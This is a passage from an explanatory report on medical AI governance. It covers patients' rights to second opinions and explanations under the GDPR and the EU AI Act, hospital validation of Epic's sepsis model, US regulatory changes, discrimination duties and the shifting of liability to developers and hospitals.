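5. There are no compelling reasons against a right to a second opinion.
6. Patients should therefore have this right when AI is used in their diagnosis.

They mean a positive right, so the health system would have to arrange second opinions, not just allow them. For the third premise, they point out that a patient who refuses AI avoids its mistakes but also loses its benefits, and that refusing does nothing to correct the mistakes. As AI improves, patients will be more tempted to give up the right to refuse. A second opinion lets them keep the AI's help and check its conclusions.

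Doctors make inaccurate and biased decisions too, so the second premise does not justify making the right specific to AI. Ploug and Holm offer three reasons for doing so. Doctors can adapt an explanation to a patient's needs in a way that AI cannot. Automation bias and loss of skill weaken the doctor's own check on the software. And a model that does not change gives the same answer to the same data, so running it again is pointless, while a doctor who looks again may notice a mistake.

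The first reason is weak in the lung case, because a radiologist can still describe the nodule and say what she thinks of it. It matters more in the future Ploug and Holm expect, where some AI diagnoses are better than any doctor's but no doctor can reconstruct them. They think patients should have a right to be offered those diagnoses too. A second opinion would then partly replace the explanation nobody could give.

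#### Independence

Ploug and Holm allow that the second opinion could come from another AI system if it is substantially independent of the first, but they leave open what independence requires. The answer makes a large difference. In an invented example, two systems assess the same 1,000 patients for cancer, and each is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the second system repeats about 10 of the first system's 100 errors. If their errors are related, perhaps because the developers used similar training data, the second system might repeat 60.

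| Result for 1,000 patients | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems right | 810 | 860 |
| The systems disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Both systems wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Share of agreed diagnoses that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

When a patient's second result matches the first, the chance of a mistake falls from 10 percent to 1.2 percent if the systems' errors are unrelated, but only to 6.5 percent if the systems share errors. The patient has no way of knowing which is the case.

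In both versions, each system is right half the time when they disagree, so somebody still has to decide between them. A second AI system can identify doubtful cases cheaply, but a patient who gets conflicting answers will probably need a doctor.

A second doctor may not be independent either. Ploug and Holm define a second opinion as one that the treating doctor's views have not influenced. The lung patient's second radiologist should therefore read the scan before seeing the first report or the 87 percent figure. If the second hospital runs the same software on every scan, she may get the same mistake from a different doctor.

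#### Delay and cost

Patients can currently get second opinions only when treatment is not urgent, because another doctor needs time to study the notes and perhaps order more tests. But Ploug and Holm note that automation bias is more likely when clinicians are short of time, so emergency patients are among those who most need an independent check. They say emergencies would require a different approach. A second AI system might be fast enough, but an emergency team would have no time to investigate conflicting results.

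A second opinion from a doctor is expensive and takes that doctor away from other patients. Ploug and Holm expect competition between developers to make AI opinions affordable, and think patients might eventually be offered only those. They do not settle who should pay, beyond saying that the health system should bear most of the duty, with criteria such as how important the decision is and how likely the AI is to be wrong. A hospital that has never measured its software's errors could not apply the second criterion.

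The right to a second opinion also does little to protect patients from missed findings, because a patient who hears that her scan is clear is unlikely to ask for one.

### A longer list of rights

In 2025, Ploug, Holm and three co-authors proposed a broader set of patient rights. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, patients whose diagnosis or treatment plan involves AI should have the right to:

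- request an explanation
- give or withdraw consent
- seek a second opinion
- refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data without consent

The last right would apply if, for example, a health service scanned people's public social media posts for signs of depression. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which regulates systems according to their risk. The proposal's authors object that this approach gives patients no part in the regulation and ignores that they may disagree about how much inaccuracy or bias is acceptable.

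Ploug and Holm's 2023 article makes the related argument that regulators can reduce the average risk of a system but cannot deal with the risk to a particular patient in a particular clinic. That is true, but a patient can address her own risk only if she knows enough to notice it. Ploug and Holm want to add rights to risk-based regulation rather than replace it, partly because such regulation relieves patients of some of the burden of protecting themselves.

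*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* describes several situations in which these rights may fail. An unconscious patient cannot exercise them. Someone else has to exercise them for children or people with dementia, and relatives and clinicians may disagree about what the patient would want. People with poor digital skills may find the rights hardest to use even though they have the most to gain. According to the commentary, whether the rights improve safety and autonomy in practice is an empirical question.

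Ploug and Holm argue from principle and report no cases of patients who contested an AI-supported diagnosis. They also say that only evidence can show how often patients would use a right to a second opinion. Patients may rarely use such a right, since few patients in Medicare Advantage appeal insurance decisions even though most appeals succeed.

A useful trial would give some patients with an AI-supported diagnosis an explanation and an easy way to request a review, and give others the usual care. Independent experts would establish which diagnoses were wrong. If reviews corrected 10 wrong diagnoses but changed 15 correct ones to wrong ones, the right to contest would have made patients less safe, even if they valued it.

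### When EU data protection law applies to a diagnosis

Patients in the EU already have some of these rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Automated decisions that use health data also require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

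Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply if a radiologist made the lung patient's diagnosis, and the patient may lose its safeguards. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because human oversight that is meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

A radiologist's signature doesn't necessarily remove the claim. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, requires meaningful human involvement, which van Kolfschooten (2024) explains in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*. The person must be competent to assess the decision and able to change it. Someone who approves whatever the software produces would not meet that standard.

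#### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

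The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's statement that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse.

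Van Kolfschooten thinks the ruling makes a broad interpretation possible in health care. For example, an AI system's advice that a patient is eligible for a clinical trial could count as a decision, even if a health professional makes the final selection. She is less sure about software that helps a doctor diagnose skin cancer. Whether Article 22 applies would probably depend on how much weight the doctor gave the output in each case.

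That would be hard for a patient to prove. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score is probably relying on the score, but a radiologist who agrees with nearly all of an accurate system's findings may have reached the same conclusions independently. In the lung pathology trial, most of the wrong diagnoses that matched the AI's were ones the pathologists had also made without it. A court would need to know what the lung patient's radiologist would have decided alone, and hospital records rarely show that. Oddly, the patient's claim would also be stronger the less carefully her radiologist had checked.

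#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

SCHUFA did not settle how much an organisation has to explain. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and legal scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Van Kolfschooten warned in 2024 that the lack of a court ruling could make the right ineffective.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was taken, and that the explanation must enable them to understand and challenge the decision. This is close to Ploug and Holm's view that an explanation should be judged by whether it allows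 an effective challenge.

MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that an organisation must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. If the organisation thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. It can therefore no longer refuse to explain simply by claiming secrecy, as SCHUFA had tried to do.

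If Article 22 covered the lung patient's diagnosis, she could presumably find out that the software had used her smoking history, and correct that history. But the ruling may not help her if the radiologist's involvement takes the diagnosis outside Article 22.

#### What the GDPR leaves out

Van Kolfschooten identifies limits to the protection Article 22 gives patients even where it applies. Human intervention comes at the end of the process, which may be too late if an automated insulin pump has already given the wrong dose. A patient can ask a person to review an automated decision but cannot demand that a person make it instead. The organisation must let her express her views but does not have to act on them, and it may be able to use an automated system to decide her challenge. She may never find out that the original decision was automated.

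Van Kolfschooten proposes interpreting Article 22 of the GDPR in light of the values behind patients' rights. This would allow automated medical decisions under certain conditions. An insulin system, for instance, could record whether food or exercise had led to each dose and let the patient request more information. The GDPR has practical advantages for patients, since every member state has a data protection authority and health-care institutions have data protection officers. But she considers informed consent a much stronger right than the GDPR's right to an explanation, because courts have defined it and hospitals have procedures for it.

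### Why the AI Act may not fill the gap

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions involving high-risk AI. It looks more useful to the lung patient than Article 22 of the GDPR because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. Ankolekar says the Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven recommendations.

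Van Kolfschooten, however, writes that Article 86 explicitly excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. The right covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those that determine access to certain services and benefits. Most diagnostic software instead counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device. Ankolekar is right that much medical AI will be high-risk, but that alone does not bring it under Article 86.

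An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment moves the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. If van Kolfschooten is right about Article 86, the lung patient will have no right to an explanation under it even after those dates.

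*Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* observes that the Act mostly imposes obligations rather than creates rights. People can complain that someone has broken the Act, but patients will mostly have to enforce their rights after a system has harmed them. *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (2025) proposes a charter as one remedy. According to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, the charter would include a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact. The first right would help a patient whose radiologist had simply accepted the software's score only if it defined "automated" more broadly than Article 22 does.

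## Safeguards that hospitals, developers and regulators would carry

Patients can correct mistakes in their own records, but finding out how often a tool misses cancer takes results from many patients, which only hospitals, developers and regulators can collect. Several proposals would make these institutions responsible for finding a tool's errors. The simplest would have a hospital test the tool on its own patients before using it.

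### What local tests found about Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health-record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. A hospital can check such a model in four steps:

1. Staff run the model in the background, so that it scores patients but sends no alerts.
2. They record which patients later develop sepsis, using a definition they fixed in advance.
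3. They count how many of those patients the model would have flagged in time, and how many others it would have flagged by mistake.
4. They choose the score at which an alert should sound, or decide not to use the model.

The hospital provides the resources for this safeguard, mostly staff time. Health systems commonly skip it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

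Outside researchers tested Epic's model instead. Wong and colleagues published a validation in 2021, and several more followed. These studies found that the model was poor at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, and that its scores did not match patients' actual risk. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the outside tests, so at worst the model did no better than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of the sepsis model and four other Epic tools, and found lower and more variable accuracy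 than Epic had reported.

One possible reason is that the first sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order comes too late to help.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. In a video call in February 2025, Epic staff said its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

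| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of the sepsis cases tested | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test because the model could not yet score them reliably | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's claim was fairly well supported this time. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those sites. But in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old model, while 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the new one.

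The table also shows why a good average is not enough for a particular hospital. To catch 60 percent of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at 14, while Emory had to set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases, and nobody on the wards would have been able to tell.

Even at the right setting, the 60 percent figure overstates how much the model helps patients in Michigan. Epic advises against using first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet, and 30 of every 100 sepsis patients there already met the criteria for sepsis by then. The model caught 60 percent of the other 70, or 42 of the original 100. False alarms were also common. Out of 1,000 Michigan patients in the test, the model would flag about 25 of the 41 with sepsis and about 160 of those without it.

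In these results, as in most tests of a tool already in use, the tool could affect the outcome used to judge it. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. But the definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, and an alert would have mattered most to them. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

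### How many hospitals test their tools

ONC, the federal office that certifies health-record software, published a 2024 survey of hospitals. Among those using predictive AI, 82 percent said they had evaluated it for accuracy and 74 percent for bias, and 79 percent said they had evaluated or monitored it after it went into use. The share that had evaluated all or most of their models was 71 percent for accuracy, up from 63 percent a year earlier, and 57 percent for bias, up from 44 percent.

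A study described by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health gives lower figures, with 61 percent of hospitals testing for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. These are close to ONC's 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so the gap between the two sources may come mainly from different definitions of testing.

Both sets of figures are self-reported by hospitals. About half of the hospitals answered ONC's survey, typically through their chief information officer. In 2024, 15 percent did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21 percent did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. The survey does not show how thorough the tests were, or whether a bad result ever led a hospital to drop a tool.

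Small, rural and independent hospitals test AI models less, and they usually have fewer staff who could do it. They also have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose a rural hospital treats 50 people with sepsis a year and its model actually catches 60 percent of cases. After a year of testing, the hospital's estimate could plausibly fall anywhere between 46 and 74 percent. Michigan, with 1,345 cases, could narrow its estimate to between 57 and 62 percent.

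Hospitals could pool their results, as the four health systems in the sepsis study did when they ran the same analysis separately and combined the findings without sharing any patient's data. Price mentions national accreditation laboratories as another place for this work, which would spread the cost. A laboratory could tell a rural hospital that a model performs poorly everywhere, but not where to set the alert threshold, because that varied so much even among four large health systems.

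Hospitals cannot rely on published research to show how medical AI performs with real patients. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half used exam-style medical questions, and only 5 percent used data from real patients.

### Monitoring, audits and incident reports

A tool that passes its first test can get worse when a hospital's patients or equipment change, or when the developer updates the software. Monitoring means repeating the test at intervals to catch a decline that individual clinicians would miss because each sees too few cases.

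Monitoring protects patients only if the hospital acts on bad results. A hospital could decide in advance, for instance, that if its sepsis model catches fewer than half of cases in any quarter, it will turn off the alerts until someone has found the cause. This is hard because staff come to depend on the tool. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but could not because the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care. A hospital that depends on alerts this much may also be unable to switch off a faulty model, so it needs a fallback, such as regular checks by nurses, before it starts using the model.

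Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk AI systems to monitor them. If a hospital has reason to think that a system poses a risk to health, it will have to suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, will not apply before December 2027.

An audit can find mistakes that routine monitoring misses, because auditors look at cases nobody had doubted. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes software by Oxipit, one of the consultancy's clients, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. People regularly check a sample of these reports. Such audits can be expensive. If one in 500 X-rays that the software calls normal shows something serious, auditors would have to read about 1,500 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at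 least one. The result also depends on who hires the auditors and chooses the sample, because a developer has an obvious interest in a clean report. A regulator or accreditation body could draw the sample itself and charge developers a fee.

Incident reporting costs much less. Clinicians file a report when they think software contributed to a mistake, and someone collects the reports from many hospitals. One odd missed case a year would mean little to a single hospital, but if all 731 hospitals with Epic's newer sepsis model reported one, the pattern might be clear within months. But clinicians can only report errors they notice. A radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear doesn't know there is an error to report, so incident reports will contain more false alarms than missed cases, and the number of reports cannot be used as an error rate.

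### Published facts about a tool, and their repeal

A hospital that cannot test a tool could at least read how the developer built and tested it. An ONC rule known as HTI-1 gave American hospitals access to such facts. By the end of 2024, developers of certified record software had to supply "source attributes" for decision support, in plain language. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what these included:

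- who developed the tool and who funded it
- its intended use, and uses for which it was not suitable
- descriptions of the training and test data
- whether it used data on patients' demographics, health status or social circumstances

ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

In October 2026 ONC repealed the requirement. From 28 December 2026, its new rule, HTI-5, removes all the source attributes and a duty on developers to manage the risks of predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC based its decision partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The government expects the whole rule, which also drops many requirements unrelated to AI, to save more than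 $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

Developers had an interest in saying that nobody used the labels, but the claim is easy to believe, because a doctor with dozens of alerts in a shift will not stop to read about training data. That is a poor reason to abolish the labels, because the people who choose the software need them most. A purchasing committee at a children's hospital needs to find out once, before buying, whether a developer trained its model only on adults. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement.

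Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, and Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements for this reason. It also notes that ONC does not expect developers to pass their savings on through lower prices. A large health system may get the facts it asks for, but a small hospital has less bargaining power, especially since 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic health record system.

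In January 2026, Handler reports, the FDA also signalled looser oversight of some kinds of decision support, which leaves more of the responsibility for safety with developers and health systems.

### The duty not to discriminate

One federal duty on hospitals remains in force under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include software and paper tools, such as a flowchart for deciding which patients to see first, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Since May 2025 hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that could discriminate and to reduce the risk.

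In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The government's notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision support among the affected provisions, and it confirms that the rest of the rule stands. It is less clear how strictly the government will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology pointed out that the health department had changed its priorities, reorganised and taken down several online guides to compliance.

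The repeal of the source attributes makes this duty harder to meet. ONC had said the attributes would help clinicians comply with the rule on discrimination. From the end of December, a hospital will still have to look for tools that could discriminate, but certification will no longer require the developer to tell it whether a tool uses patients' race.

Testing whether a model works worse for some groups also takes more patients than testing its overall accuracy. Wong and colleagues checked Epic's newer model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found that it was not clearly worse for any group after they adjusted for how common sepsis was. That is encouraging, but MetroHealth had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. If the model caught 60 percent of such patients in the long run, a sample of 30 could easily show anything from 42 to 78 percent, so a fairly large disadvantage might have gone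 undetected.

### The Lancet argument about harms to groups

*Who's really in the loop?*, the 2026 Lancet article by Abulibdeh and co-authors, argues that better checking by clinicians cannot solve this kind of problem. They give three reasons:

1. AI can spread existing inequalities through health care on a scale that no individual's prejudice could.
2. Some harms fall on people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, and a single reviewer, whom the rules imagine as neutral, will not detect them.
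3. Clinicians work under constraints that stop them from questioning the software properly.

They conclude that making the clinician responsible for each case hides the part institutions play. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people and organisations that help produce an unjust outcome share responsibility for changing it, even if none of them did anything normally considered wrong. A developer, a purchasing manager and a busy doctor could each act reasonably and together still produce worse care for one group.

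An invented example supports the second reason, and shows that an ordinary audit can fail in the same way as a reviewer. Suppose a sepsis model produces these results:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients with sepsis | 45 of 100 caught | 75 of 100 caught | 60% |
| White patients with sepsis | 256 of 400 caught | 224 of 400 caught | 60% |
| Both races | 60% | 60% | 60% |

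An auditor who compares Black patients with white patients, or women with men, will find no difference. The auditor would have to check Black women separately to see that the model misses more than half of them. A doctor who treats a few such patients a year sees too few to notice.

The Lancet article proposes three pathways. Clinicians would consider AI output as one input among others in their deliberations. Communities would share in governing AI systems and could suspend a harmful one. The law would shift liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools.

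The first pathway seems the weakest, because it still relies on clinicians to weigh the software's advice correctly, which the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did badly. It may also be unworkable in poorer countries. According to the article itself, oversight that assumes a person is always available is unrealistic where clinicians have extremely large numbers of patients, and could add to the risk.

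#### Patients with a vote

Community governance would give patients votes on which tools a hospital buys and whether it keeps them. Patients are well placed to judge the trade-offs that remain after testing, such as how many people should have unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics so that one more case of sepsis is found early, though they are not especially qualified to judge an AUROC. Spector-Bagdady and London similarly think that hospital standards in general should not ignore patients' preferences but cannot rest on them alone.

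The power to suspend a tool would give patients more influence than seats on a committee, where two patients among twelve members could be outvoted. But a group that suspended a useful sepsis alert after one bad case might cause more deaths than it prevented, so it would need the results of local tests as much as doctors do. The hospital would have to pay for that analysis, and for the patients' time and training if it wanted members other than the retired and well-off. There is little evidence so far on whether hospitals with such arrangements choose safer tools.

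### Committees that only sign

Having a committee sign off instead of one clinician may change very little. In ONC's survey, 66 percent of hospitals with predictive AI said a special committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it. Seventy-four percent named more than one responsible body, and a quarter named four. Several bodies might review a tool carefully from different angles, or each might assume another has checked it. A committee needs what Duke Health lists for clinicians: knowledge of the system, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. If it considered 30 tools in a one-hour monthly meeting, for example, it would have two minutes for each.

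The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published the main American guidance in September 2025. It covers governance, transparency, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias, but it is not binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. It also recommends local validation and monitoring, which hospitals may interpret flexibly, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*. This flexibility makes the guidance usable in a hospital with no data scientists, but it also allows a hospital to describe almost any procedure as validation.

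In June 2026 the Joint Commission introduced a voluntary certificate for hospitals that use AI responsibly (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), the certificate covers an organisation's governance and does not assess individual AI products, so a hospital could hold it and still run a sepsis model that misses most cases. A more demanding version would require hospitals to publish, for each tool, the date of the last local test, the result, and what they did in response. Outsiders could then check whether a hospital's AI committee had ever refused, changed or withdrawn a tool, and so judge whether the committee was working or only symbolic.

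### Moving liability to developers and hospitals

Liability would give hospitals and developers a financial reason to test AI systems carefully. Suppose a local test costs $100,000 and would prevent $500,000 in patient injuries. If the hospital expects to pay for only 10 percent of that harm, because most injured patients sue their doctors or sue nobody, the test saves it $50,000, which is less than the test costs. If it expects to pay for 40 percent, the test saves it $200,000 and is worth doing. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to test a model on more varied patients.

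At present, developers have reasons to keep the clinician responsible. Hardian Health, which advises device makers, says manufacturers use the clinician in the loop to shift risk from their products to users and to keep their devices in a lower regulatory class. Manufacturers are often vague about what the clinician should do, such as whether to judge the case before looking at the output. This makes it easy to say, if something goes wrong, that the clinician should have caught it.

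Hardian proposes that manufacturers gather enough evidence to claim that clinicians can "rely" on a tool, and it cites the company Skin Analytics as proof that this is possible. Hardian sells advice on product strategy, so it may profit if manufacturers agree. Still, the idea would clarify who is responsible, because a company that tells doctors they may rely on its output would find it hard to blame a doctor for doing so.

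Shared liability helps patients only after an injury, and only if they discover that software was involved, which seldom happens when the harm comes from a missed alert. Heavy liability might also lead developers to withdraw useful tools from small hospitals, where they cannot be sure that anyone has set the alert correctly. Unless the law forbids it, a developer can also write a contract that passes the cost of any claim back to the hospital. A rural hospital that depends on one company for its entire record system will probably sign.
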